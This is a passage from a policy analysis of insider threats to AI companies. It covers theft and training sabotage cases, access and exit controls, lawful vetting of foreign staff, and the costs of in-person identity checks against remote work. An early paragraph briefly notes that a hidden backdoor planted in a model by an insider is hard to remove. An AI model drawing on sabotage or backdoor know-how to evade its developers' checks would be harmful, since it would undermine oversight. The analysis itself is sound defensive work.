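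Reese and colleagues find an incident at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, potentially more interesting because it involved sabotage. An intern allegedly interfered with a model's training by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. They took this from a Reuters report that cited a Chinese news source, and they acknowledge that little information is available. The details in their list also need some care, because they date the charge against Ding to 2022, but prosecutors filed it in March 2024.

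If the allegation is true, a very junior person could damage a model without stealing anything. The damage may also be hard to undo. After a several-year programme, Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a hidden backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. A company that discovers sabotage may therefore have to retrain the model from an earlier copy.

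### False identities and real names

The table lists publicly known cases of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access that involved AI or companies that work on it.

| Case | Conduct | Identity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Engineer copied data-centre secrets | Own name | Jury conviction for theft, under appeal |
| Tesla | Engineers took source code to a Chinese company | No report of a false one | Accusation |
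| Yahoo | Engineer took source code | No report of a false one | Accusation in a lawsuit |
| ByteDance | Intern sabotaged training | No report of a false one | Press report at third hand |
| Anthropic's supplier | Forum users reached an unreleased model | No report of a false one | Press report, which Anthropic was investigating in April 2026 |
| Defence contractor in California | North Korean worker stole export-controlled data | False | Justice Department account, two facilitators in prison |

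Three of the four thefts in the table apparently involve people who used their real names, though only the Google thief has been convicted. The defence contractor develops equipment that uses AI, so it is only partly an AI company. PurpleDelta's "Patrick" held a job at an AI company under a false identity, but Recorded Future did not document a theft there.

Six cases are too few to estimate how common each kind of theft is, and which cases become public depends on who wants to publicise them. A company whose engineer leaves for a competitor has a reason to sue, because a court can stop the competitor from using what the engineer took. But a company that hired a North Korean worker has more reason to keep quiet. Prosecutors may also charge a facilitator with fraud without establishing what the worker copied.

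The count also leaves out undetected thefts by genuine employees. Google found Ding's earlier uploads after he had promoted his start-up at an investor conference. Someone who passed the same files to an intelligence service and stayed in his job might never have attracted attention.

Even in a complete count of thefts, genuine employees could outnumber impostors simply because companies employ far more of them. Suppose a company has 990 genuine employees, one in 500 of whom steals, and ten impostors, one in ten of whom steals. It can expect about two thefts by genuine employees and one by an impostor, although each impostor is 50 times as likely to steal. The company should try to keep impostors out, but it also needs controls that work whoever the thief is.

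### Controls on people who already have access

According to the indictment, while Ding worked at Google the company logged file transfers, required a second login step, restricted sensitive documents to people whose work related to them, limited network access from China and trained its staff to protect secrets. Prosecutors had a reason to present these measures favourably, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to guard it. Still, the case shows in unusual detail how such controls can fail.

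**Least privilege** means giving people only the access their current work requires. Google applied a version of this, but Ding's permissions were broad. He worked on software for GPUs, and the secrets he took included design specifications for two versions of the TPU, a different chip. He may have needed some of them, but with narrower permissions, somebody would have had to decide which ones.

Requiring **two people to approve** an action works best when the action is rare and dangerous, such as copying model weights. It would have been impractical for the documents Ding took, because he uploaded about three files a day on average and Google's engineers presumably open many more than that for legitimate reasons. The badge scans also show how readily a colleague may do someone a favour. The second person should therefore work outside the requester's team, see exactly what they are approving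 and have time to refuse.

For changes to training code, the second person has to read the code before it runs. Reese and colleagues also describe how Apple's Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI models on its servers, regularly replaces its computing environments with fresh ones, so any change an insider makes in one disappears at the next refresh. Refreshing doesn't help if the insider has altered the master copy from which the company builds each new environment, so changes to that copy need the strictest approval.

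**Limits on copying** protect weights better than documents, because weights are large files that few people need to move. A company can keep weights on servers that allow only small outgoing transfers. For documents, it can block uploads from its laptops to personal cloud accounts and show the most sensitive documents in a window that doesn't allow copying. These document controls would have made Ding's method harder, though he could have retyped the important parts.

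Logs are useful only if somebody searches them. According to the indictment, Google did not reconstruct Ding's year of uploads until about three weeks after it had questioned him about the December files. A search on 8 December could have found more than 1,000 files before he had booked his flight. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports trial evidence that he moved the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after he had signed the statement that he no longer had any. When a company finds one suspicious upload, it should suspend the person's access to sensitive files and search their whole history the same day. A signed promise to delete files is no substitute, although the company may want one for a later lawsuit.

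**Exit procedures** should start as soon as someone resigns. The company can remove access to weights and unreleased models that day, let the employee finish less sensitive work, and collect the devices and badge on the last day. It should also review what the employee copied before resigning. A review of the last 90 days would have found Ding's December upload but missed his earlier uploads, which had ended almost eight months before he resigned. For people with sensitive access, the review should cover at least two years, if the company can legally keep the logs that long.

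**Support and reporting channels** can help earlier than any of this. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge may have thought it was a harmless favour. Training should mention such requests specifically, and staff should have someone outside their team whom they can ask in confidence. They are more likely to ask if the first response to a report is a conversation rather than an accusation.

An employee who is in debt, is under pressure from a foreign official or feels badly treated needs a way to ask for help without automatically losing his job. The company can temporarily move him away from the model weights while it deals with the problem. It should also make outside work easy to declare, so that honest people with second jobs don't get used to hiding them. These measures might not have stopped Ding, who began copying files before the first job offer mentioned in the indictment. Against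 someone like him, the company has to rely on narrow permissions and on people who read the logs.

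## Keeping the vetting lawful and fair to foreign staff

An employer who vets too little may end up paying a North Korean worker, which can break sanctions law even if the worker deceived everyone at the company. Clumsy vetting can break the laws on discrimination, privacy and background reports, and it most hurts honest foreign employees, whom AI companies depend on.

### Liability for paying a North Korean worker

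An employer that was deceived into breaking sanctions can still be held liable, because the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces them on a strict-liability basis, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, warns that an unwitting employer may also be liable under export controls. A criminal conviction is harder to obtain, because prosecutors have to prove that the company broke the sanctions wilfully.

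In 2025 the maximum penalty for each violation was $377,700 or twice the value of the payment, whichever was greater. If a company paid an impostor $150,000 in 26 instalments and OFAC treated each as a violation, the maximum would be about $9.8 million. But when the conduct isn't egregious, OFAC's enforcement guidelines start at $10,000 for each payment of this size, or $260,000 in all. If the company reports the payments before OFAC learns of them, the starting point falls to half their value, or $75,000. OFAC can then reduce the penalty for a company that had sensible checks, cooperated and fixed the weakness.

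In practice, deceived employers seem to have escaped penalties so far. Fisch, Junck and colleagues of the law firm Skadden write in *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* that neither OFAC nor the Justice Department had brought an enforcement action against a company for hiring such a worker by mistake. They still warn that a company with deficient controls could be exposed to criminal liability. Prosecutors would have to prove wilfulness, so the warning probably matters most to a company that ignores clear evidence and keeps paying the worker.

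Morgan Lewis therefore advises companies to suspend automated payments as soon as they identify a potentially sanctioned worker, and to consider disclosing the case to OFAC. But state law may require the company to pay final wages quickly. Welling and colleagues suggest putting the disputed money in a blocked or escrow account while lawyers work out what the company may pay. Many impostors have nothing to do with North Korea, and the company may owe them their wages. If it stops somebody's pay because of an accent, it could owe the wages and face a discrimination claim.

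### What American recruiters may and may not do

The table gives one example of lawful and one of unlawful conduct under each of the main American rules.

| Rule | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| National origin and race (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act) | Ask every finalist to describe the trip from home to the airport | Ask only finalists with Korean names |
| Citizenship (Immigration and Nationality Act) | Ask everyone whether they may work in the United States and will need a visa sponsor | Advertise for "US citizens only" when no law or government contract requires it |
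| Work-eligibility papers (Form I-9) | Let each new hire choose from the official list of documents | Demand a green card from a new hire who has shown a valid driving licence and Social Security card |
| Remote inspection of those papers | Join E-Verify, then inspect copies and hold a live video call with every remote hire | Inspect citizens' papers by video but make foreign-born remote hires come in |
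| Background reports (Fair Credit Reporting Act) | Get written consent on a separate form, and show candidates the report before rejecting them over it | Bury the consent in the application form |
| California background reports (ICRAA) | Describe the inquiry, get written consent and offer a copy | Commission a secret report on a candidate's foreign ties |
| Biometric data (Illinois law) | Explain why and for how long, and get a written release before scanning a face | Run face-matching software on saved interview images without asking |
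| Disability (Americans with Disabilities Act) | Offer an alternative to the camera or the trip | Reject candidates because they asked for one |

The citizenship rule protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. It doesn't protect employees on temporary work visas, although Title VII still protects them from discrimination based on national origin. So the people a nationality-based security policy would affect first are among those with the weakest legal protection.

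Export controls treat a permanent resident much like a citizen, so they usually don't justify hiring only citizens, though some employers think they do. An AI company could lawfully copy Coinbase's citizenship rule for a sensitive job only if a law, regulation or government contract required citizenship.

Form I-9, on which American employers record that a new hire may work in the country, is a poor defence against impostors. Employers have to accept documents that reasonably appear genuine, so a good forgery can pass. A company can run a stricter identity check on everyone with the same level of access, but it should keep that check separate from the form. General Motors combined its export-control check with its work-eligibility check and required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. In 2023 it paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's discrimination case. An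 AI company can avoid this problem by accepting any combination of documents that meets its identity standard.

Employers outside E-Verify need someone to examine the documents in the new hire's presence, and the law lets them appoint almost anyone. Welling and colleagues warn that facilitators help impostors pass both in-person and remote inspections. The employer should choose the examiner itself, because an impostor allowed to pick a "neighbour" for the job will pick a facilitator.

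The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an outside company compiles the background report. Before rejecting a candidate because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a reasonable time to respond. This is useful as well as fair, because private reports often list someone else's criminal charges. The consent form doesn't protect the victim of a stolen identity, because the impostor signs it and the employer then searches the records of a person who never agreed.

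Under the Illinois biometric law, people can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the rules negligently and $5,000 if it does so recklessly. The law covers scans of face geometry but not ordinary photographs, so it generally doesn't apply when a recruiter compares a passport with an interview screenshot by eye. Texas and Washington have their own biometric laws. A company that records interviews should tell candidates first, because California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

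Disability law can change how an employer checks a candidate's identity, but the employer can still do the check. It has to make reasonable adjustments, such as a phone interview or a home visit by an agent, unless they would cause undue hardship. It also needs a person to review any software alert, because a tremor or facial paralysis might set off a deepfake detector.

### Britain and the European Union

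Britain's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race, so an employer risks a discrimination claim if it checks the right to work only of applicants who seem foreign. Civil penalties for breaching British sanctions have also been subject to strict liability since 2022, so an employer can be fined even if it didn't know it was breaching them.

British and EU data-protection law gives special protection to face templates and fingerprints that a company uses to identify people. Consent is a weak justification in hiring because a candidate who wants the job can hardly refuse, so the employer normally needs another legal ground. It must also show that a less intrusive method wouldn't work. In 2024 Britain's data regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 leisure-centre employees to record their attendance. Protecting model weights is a much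 better reason for scanning people than timekeeping, but a company should still offer an alternative.

EU law also allows criminal-record checks only where EU or national law authorises them, so an American company can't simply buy its usual screening package for a new hire in Berlin.

The EU's AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission reads the ban as covering recruitment. A tool that rated how nervous a candidate looked would probably be illegal. The ban doesn't cover software that only compares a face with a passport, because it doesn't infer emotions. The act also classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Companies that use it will have to provide human oversight and keep records once those duties take effect.

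EU data-protection law limits decisions that software makes alone, such as an automatic rejection. Britain has loosened its version of this rule, but candidates must still be able to contest the decision and have a human review it.

### The Commerce Department's order and the offer of help

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using two of the company's models, although no employee seems to have done anything to provoke it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the technique minor and believed the order was a misunderstanding.

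The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of its kind. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that a group of cybersecurity executives asked the government to reverse it, arguing that the controls could help America's adversaries.

The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which also removed the licence requirement for a "deemed export". Under the long-standing deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

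*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. None of these conditions concerned staff vetting. The department kept the right to restore the restrictions, and Anthropic later warned investors that similar orders could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

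A week before the order, the same administration had offered AI companies help with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 120 days, until early October, to set up partnerships with companies. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting, so officials could meet the deadline without providing any. The memorandum also gives companies no right to demand this help.

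No company appears to have announced since then that it receives such help. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group on AI risks, first met in October. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* lists the committees the group set up on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. None was specifically for staff vetting, although the group's chair, Jay Clayton, called state-sponsored espionage a reality that companies must guard against.

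### The case for closer scrutiny

An arrest that month strengthened the case. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025. Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

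Prosecutors have since further alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his wife and son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites a court filing about his regular contact with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI venture.

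No court has tested these allegations yet, and the charge announced in October was illegal recording, not espionage. *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026) attributes the quoted words to his lawyer and notes that his LinkedIn profile listed an earlier job at Meta. No report suggests that he used a false name or invented his career, so an ordinary background check would probably have cleared him.

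In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic reports that people "seeking employment under false identities" have targeted the company, and warns that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic has hired from the intelligence community to watch for internal risks. It told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, but it seems not to have described the checks.

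Some campaigners treat foreign nationality as part of the problem. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Humans First, an American group that wants more oversight of AI, has raised concerns about foreign nationals at AI companies. Its chair, Amy Kremer, argues that an insider can do harm without stealing a model, just by learning what a company is working on and with whom. She is right, but an American insider can learn the same things.

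### The case against suspicion by nationality

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. This includes naturalised Americans and Americans who studied abroad, so a ban on foreign nationals would exclude a smaller share. The estimate still shows how much the field depends on people with ties to other countries. China is the main competitor for these researchers and actively recruits them.

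Foreign researchers already have other reasons to hesitate about working in the United States. The government has introduced a $100,000 payment for some new H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, reports that Anthropic listed immigration policy among its business risks. Nobody has measured how many researchers stricter vetting would drive away, and some might accept intrusive questions in return for interesting work and a high salary. A rule that bars them from the best models regardless of their answers gives them much more reason to leave.

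Suspicion based on nationality also falls on people who aren't foreign. A manager told to watch for Chinese spies may start watching Chinese Americans. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* links OpenAI's tighter security to worries about xenophobia, in an industry where many engineers are of Asian descent.

Barring foreign staff from sensitive systems improves security less than it appears to. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 technical staff are foreign and, using invented rates, one in 300 of them would steal its secrets, compared with one in 1,500 of the Americans. Foreign staff would then be five times as risky, and barring all 300 would remove about two-thirds of the likely thieves but wrongly exclude 299 people. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50, with the same mix of nationalities, would remove about 95% of the likely thieves.

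Former OpenAI staff complained about this kind of broad access. According to the Indian Express, anyone who could reach the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. An American thief could have exploited that access as easily as a foreign one. Vong was also American, as were the people who took drug tests for others.

### Judging contacts and conduct

Just Security proposes judging each person by their contacts and conduct, using the "substantive contacts" test from the arms-export rules. The OpenAI case shows that a company could apply this test too narrowly in two ways. It could review only foreign persons, which would have missed Alfozan. He was a lawful permanent resident, according to Mint, and export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. The company could also check only for contacts with the countries on the arms-export list, which includes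 China and Russia but not Saudi Arabia.

A company can close both gaps by asking everyone in a tier about ties to any foreign government. If the allegations are true, the recruitment offer from a Saudi royal is the sort of contact the company would want to discuss, but someone willing to bug a conference room would probably not have disclosed it on a questionnaire.

The test can also be too broad. An engineer who visits her parents in Shanghai every year travels regularly to China and has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and so do many of her Chinese-born colleagues. If the company disqualifies people for such contacts, it is in effect screening by nationality. Title VII can forbid a neutral-looking rule that excludes people of one national origin far more often than others, unless the employer shows that the job requires it. The act has an exception for government-imposed security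 requirements, but a company's own policy doesn't qualify.

The company should therefore talk to employees about their contacts abroad, but give much more weight to their conduct. It can ask the engineer whether anyone in Shanghai has shown an interest in her work, and tell her whom to call if somebody does. A hidden second job, a false answer on the questionnaire or repeated searches for files unrelated to her work would be reasons to restrict her access, and should have the same result for a colleague from Ohio.

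This approach can't remove nationality from every decision. Some jobs involve technology that the company may not release to certain nationals without a licence. Each licence application covers one person, and the company has to keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision. Just Security notes that the arms-export rules have a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. A company may have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests, however trustworthy they are. It should limit the exclusion to those tests and record which rule requires it.

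### Whether to override California's law

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) matters because most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in the state. If a company hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, it must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report, which would show a spy what the company knows about him. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence.

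Just Security proposes that Congress override the procedural parts of ICRAA and similar laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The concern is reasonable, but the problem may be narrower than Lyons suggests. ICRAA already exempts reports that an employer commissions because it suspects an employee of wrongdoing, so the conflict is mostly about routine checks on people whom nobody yet suspects.

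Most of the people these checks flag will be innocent, because foreign agents are rare. If two of 500 people screened work for a foreign state, a check that flags 80% of agents and 3% of everyone else will flag about 15 innocent people. Some of them may share a name with somebody on a list, and they can't point out the mistake unless they have a copy of the report.

An applicant who is refused a government security clearance normally gets a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and can appeal. If the proposed exemption let companies withhold the report without requiring an explanation or an appeal, AI staff would have less protection than applicants for secret government work. A better exemption would let the company withhold the sensitive passages but require it to tell the person the general reason for its decision and to let an independent reviewer read the full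 report.

Just Security also suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. This would protect intelligence sources, but neither the company nor the employee could check the reasoning. Some companies may also hesitate to send the government a list of their foreign staff. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". The filing describes a risk and doesn't claim that officials have taken such action.

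### The same check for everyone in a tier

A company can meet most of these demands by giving everyone in an access tier the same check, whatever their nationality. It should write down what the check covers, why the jobs in that tier need it, who sees the results and when it deletes them. This record would help the company answer a discrimination claim or, if an impostor got through, show OFAC that it had taken precautions. Local law may still require changes to the check, which the company should also record.

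No software alert or single contact should decide the outcome. A trained reviewer from outside the hiring team should read the file and then speak to the person. If possible, the name, photograph and birthplace should be hidden on the first reading. If the reviewer recommends refusing the job or restricting access, the person should get the reasons in writing and be able to appeal to somebody who had no part in the decision. Ten working days would be a reasonable limit for most appeals. An employee should stay on full pay during the appeal unless sanctions law prevents it.

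In an emergency, the company can cut off access before the appeal, but it should act as quickly against an American as against anyone else.

The company should also count how many people of each national origin the check flags, and how often appeals succeed. If 12 of 15 appeals succeed, the check is flagging the wrong people. An impostor can appeal too, but would have to come to the hearing in person with his documents.

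## Weighing the security gained against the cost to remote work

Honest people bear most of the burden of vetting, because nearly all candidates are honest. The employer also spends money and staff time, and loses good candidates who take a job elsewhere. Whether a safeguard is justified depends on how much damage someone in the job could do and how often the company's staff come to an office anyway.

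### Who pays for each safeguard

The entries in this table are judgements.

| Safeguard | Cost to the candidate | Cost to the employer | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and reference checks | A few days' wait | A fee and some staff time | People whose reports contain somebody else's records |
| Video interview with local questions | Almost nothing | A few minutes | People who can't use video, unless they may choose the phone |
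| Identity check by a nearby agent | About half a day | A fee | People who live far from any agent |
| Visit to an office | One to several days, perhaps a visa | Travel, lodging and staff time | Some carers and disabled people, and anyone refused a visa |
| Access in steps | A slower start | Weeks of reduced output | Hardly anyone |
| No remote work | A commute or a move | Office space and fewer candidates | Everyone who can't relocate |

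An employer can pay for the candidate's trip and the day's lost wages, but the candidate still faces a delay, which matters if they have another offer that expires soon.

Some checks take none of the candidate's time. In *‘Anthony from Staten Island’ said he developed a chat tool for Meta*, Gerut (2025) describes a suspected North Korean applicant to Socure, a company that sells identity-checking tools. Anthony was charming for the first 20 minutes of his interview but faltered when the questions became more complicated. His email address and phone number had been linked to his name for only a few weeks, and Socure employees who had worked at Meta when he claimed to be there didn't know him. Rivka Little, Socure's chief growth officer, warns employers against adding so many obstacles that genuine candidates give up. She suggests checking identities in the background without asking for documents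 at the start.

Socure sells background checks of this kind, which can disadvantage some legitimate applicants. Someone who has just immigrated or left a violent partner may also have a new phone number and address, as a fake applicant might. If the software lowers their score for this, they may never learn why the employer didn't contact them.

ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up*, by contrast, calls meeting the candidate in person the most effective check. Jake Moore of the security firm ESET recommends announcing the meeting early and, for candidates abroad, sending a trusted third party, which he considers "worth the expense for the peace of mind". Neither he nor Little says how much this would cost or how many candidates an employer would lose.

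### What employees give up to work remotely

Technology workers' actual job choices give a fairly good idea of how much they value remote work. In *Home Sweet Home*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) asked 1,396 American technology workers which jobs they could have taken and which one they chose. The workers had an average of 2.4 options each, and the average offer was worth $239,000 a year. The researchers estimated how much more an in-person job had to pay for workers to choose it as often as an otherwise identical remote job.

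The answer was about 25% of total pay, or roughly $60,000 a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.5% to 40.7%. Remote jobs may also have been better in ways the researchers couldn't see, since offers weren't randomly assigned to be remote. Adjusting for employer ratings, benefits, location and other features kept the estimate between 24% and 30%, which is reassuring. Cullen and colleagues again found 25% using data on more than 3,000 workers.

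Earlier studies found 5% to 10%. They mostly asked people what pay cut they would accept, and people may understate this if they fear their employer will act on the answer. The studies also covered all kinds of workers. In one such survey, IT workers who earned more than $150,000 put the figure at 15.8%, so the different samples explain part of the gap.

In this study, "remote" includes jobs with some office days. When Cullen and colleagues separated fully and partly remote jobs, their estimates implied that workers would give up about 29% of their pay for a fully remote job and 26% for a partly remote one, a difference that could easily be chance. Workers seem to mind coming in every day far more than coming in sometimes. A single visit to prove who they are should therefore put off few of them, although the study didn't ask about visits, and its averages may not apply to someone who lives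 a six-hour flight away.

Companies don't pay more for in-person jobs to make up for the lack of remote work. In salary data, remote jobs paid 1.1% more than in-person jobs with the same company, title, location and experience level. A company that bans remote work may therefore see no increase in its wage bill, but more people would turn down its offers.

### Staff losses after return-to-office orders

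*Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened when companies ordered employees back to the office. (The first author is Yuye Ding, not Google's Linwei Ding.) It used the online profiles of more than three million workers to track 54 large American technology and financial firms that issued such orders between 2020 and 2023. Its difference-in-differences design compares the change after an order with the change over the same period where there was no order, which removes the effect of a general wave of resignations.

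Departures rose by 13% to 14%, an increase in the rate of departures, as Fortune (2024) described it when reporting an earlier version of the study. A firm that used to lose 10% of its staff a year would lose about 11.4%, not 24%. The increase was nearly three times as large for women as for men, and highly skilled employees were more likely to leave than less skilled ones.

The average vacancy also stayed open for 63 days instead of 51, and the rate of hiring fell by 17%. At 12 extra days per vacancy, a company that fills 100 jobs a year loses more than three years of one person's work.

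The return-to-office orders may not have caused all of these departures. Mark Ma, one of the researchers, told Marketplace's *More companies want people back in the office, many full-time* (2025) that companies are more likely to issue such orders when their shares have done badly, and people leave struggling companies for other reasons as well. The economist Nick Bloom added that some firms announce a full return partly to get people to quit. For those firms, the departures saved money, though they may have included people the firm wanted to keep.

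An identity check should drive away far fewer people than a return-to-office order, which takes away something employees already have and affects them every week. The check is over in a day, and new hires know about it before they accept. The 17% is best read as a rough upper limit on the hires a company might lose over one visit. An employer could get a better number by checking its own records to see how many candidates withdraw after hearing about the appointment, and whether fewer withdraw when offered an agent near home.

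### How remote AI companies are now

The two best-known AI start-ups are not very remote. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, most staff live in the San Francisco Bay Area and come to the office regularly, while some live further away and come in one week a month. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), a job advert from August, requires all staff to spend at least 25% of their working time in an office, and more for some roles. The advert also labels the job "Remote-Friendly (Travel-Required)", so a job that looks remote in a search can still require attendance in person.

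OpenAI's *Research Program Manager* advertises a job close to model training that requires three days a week in the office, and OpenAI asks the same of a product manager for its core models. It requires five days from a senior workplace business partner. That makes sense because the job concerns the office itself, but it suggests that attendance rules depend on what the work needs as well as on what a person could steal.

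Office attendance rules also vary within larger companies. Meta has required Instagram's American staff to work in the office five days a week since February 2026, but the rule doesn't cover Facebook or WhatsApp, according to Allwork.Space's *Instagram Mandates Five-Day Return To Office For All U.S. Staff* (2025).

Job adverts describe the office attendance a company expects, which may differ from what happens. Bloom told Marketplace that phone tracking and badge data show no increase in attendance, although more companies are demanding it. A company that relies on office days to expose impostors should check who comes in.

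For a company with Anthropic's or OpenAI's office attendance rules, one in-person identity check adds very little burden. Anthropic conducts all its interviews over Google Meet, so a candidate could get an offer without meeting anyone in person. But the new hire has to come to an office soon afterwards, and the company can check their identity there. This would take perhaps half an hour, and it would need to happen before the first login.

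A start-up with twelve engineers in nine countries has no such moment and has to create one, by flying the new hire to a colleague or finding an agent. The candidate may need a visa for the trip. The cost is harder to justify for contractors. A $1,500 check is about 0.6% of the first year's pay for an engineer on $239,000, but half the fee for someone who earns $3,000 rating model answers for two weeks. Companies are unlikely to pay that, so the realistic choice is between using a cheaper check and giving the contractor less access.

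### When an in-person check pays for itself

A check is worth its price if it costs less per hire than the loss it is expected to prevent. An employer can estimate that loss by multiplying the share of hires who are impostors, the share of those impostors whom the check stops, and the average loss an impostor would cause.

Suppose that verifying someone in person costs $1,500 and stops 80% of impostors. If an impostor would cost the company $5 million, checking one saves $4 million on average, so the check is worth its cost when more than about one in 2,700 of the hires checked is an impostor. If the loss would be only $100,000, that threshold rises to about one in 53.

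A company that hires 500 people a year would reach the first threshold if it hired about one impostor every five years, and the second if it hired nine or ten every year.

All these numbers are invented. The $5 million is an average loss per impostor. Most impostors seem to want only a salary, but if one in 100 caused a loss of $500 million, the average would be $5 million even if the other 99 did no damage. The $100,000 might represent the cost of an investigation, a lawyer and a second search for the same job.

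The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | If an impostor costs $5 million | If an impostor costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 per hire, stops 80% | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 53 |
| $100 per hire, because the person comes to the office anyway | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 800 |
| $5,000 per hire, for a long flight and a visa | 1 in 800 | 1 in 16 |
| Stops only 40%, because more impostors send a helper | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 27 |
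| One honest hire in 50 withdraws, and each replacement costs $30,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 38 |

The size of the loss matters most because it varies most. Halving the check's effectiveness only doubles the threshold, while moving from one column to the other changes it fiftyfold. An employer that is unsure whether the check stops 80% or 40% of impostors can often still decide, as long as it knows what the job gives access to.

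Employers are most likely to get the first number wrong. It is the share of impostors among people about to be hired, after cheaper checks have removed some, not the share among applicants. Even if 2% of applicants were impostors, good interviews might reduce this to a small fraction of 1% by the time of an offer. The remaining impostors would also be more capable, and more likely to have somebody to send to an in-person check in their place. So the better a company's interviews are, the less an in-person check is likely to add.

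The same goes for later safeguards. If a new engineer can access only email and test data for the first month, and the company catches most impostors in that time, the average loss might fall from $5 million to $1 million. The threshold for the $1,500 check then rises to about one in 530. Employers who add up the benefits of their safeguards as if each worked alone will overestimate the total benefit.

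There are also reasons to spend more than the sum suggests. A company that couldn't survive a $500 million loss should treat the check partly as insurance, and people sensibly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. The sum also includes only the company's own losses. If a thief used stolen model weights for cyberattacks, most of the victims would be other people, and a company that considers only its own accounts will protect the weights too little. (It will also undercount the candidates' unpaid time, though that is a much smaller amount.)

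### Why one rule for everyone wastes money

Suppose a company makes 200 hires a year. Twenty get access to sensitive systems, where an impostor would cost the company $5 million, and 180 get jobs where an impostor would cost it $100,000. In each group, one hire in 500 is an impostor.

If the company flies everyone in for a $1,500 check, it spends $300,000 to avoid an expected loss of about $189,000, so it would be better off doing nothing. If it flies in only the 20, it spends $30,000 to avoid an expected loss of $160,000. The other 180 trips cost $270,000 and prevent less than $29,000 in expected losses.

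Those 180 people still need an identity check, but an agent near their home might do it for only $150. If that worked as well as the trip, checking all of them would cost $27,000 and just about pay for itself. The tier should determine how far somebody has to travel and how much else the company asks of them, but everyone should still have to prove who they are. An employee who later moves to one of the sensitive jobs can make the trip then.

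Tiered vetting is worthwhile as long as jobs differ a lot in what they give access to. If a start-up gives all twelve of its engineers administrator rights, it has only one tier and should either check all twelve strictly or, better, take the rights away from most of them.

### Three policies for the same company

The company could also choose between banning remote work, allowing it after one verified visit, and allowing it with video checks only.

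| Policy | Whom it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remote work | Nearly everyone who would do the job from abroad, and helpers who can't do the job themselves | Thieves using their own names, and a capable impostor who lives nearby | Lost candidates, relocation and office space |
| Remote work with one verified visit | Impostors who have nobody to send | A helper who attends once and then lets somebody else do the work | One trip per hire |
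| Remote work with video checks only | Careless impostors, who don't know their own city or look different later | Stand-ins, good face-swapping and laptop farms | Minutes per candidate |

Video checks cost little enough for every company to use, and they catch some people. ITPro reports that an interviewer at the security firm Netskope asked an applicant about a city where he claimed to have worked for years. He could only repeat the city's name, then panicked and ended the call. An applicant who had prepared better, or paid a local person to take the interview, would have passed.

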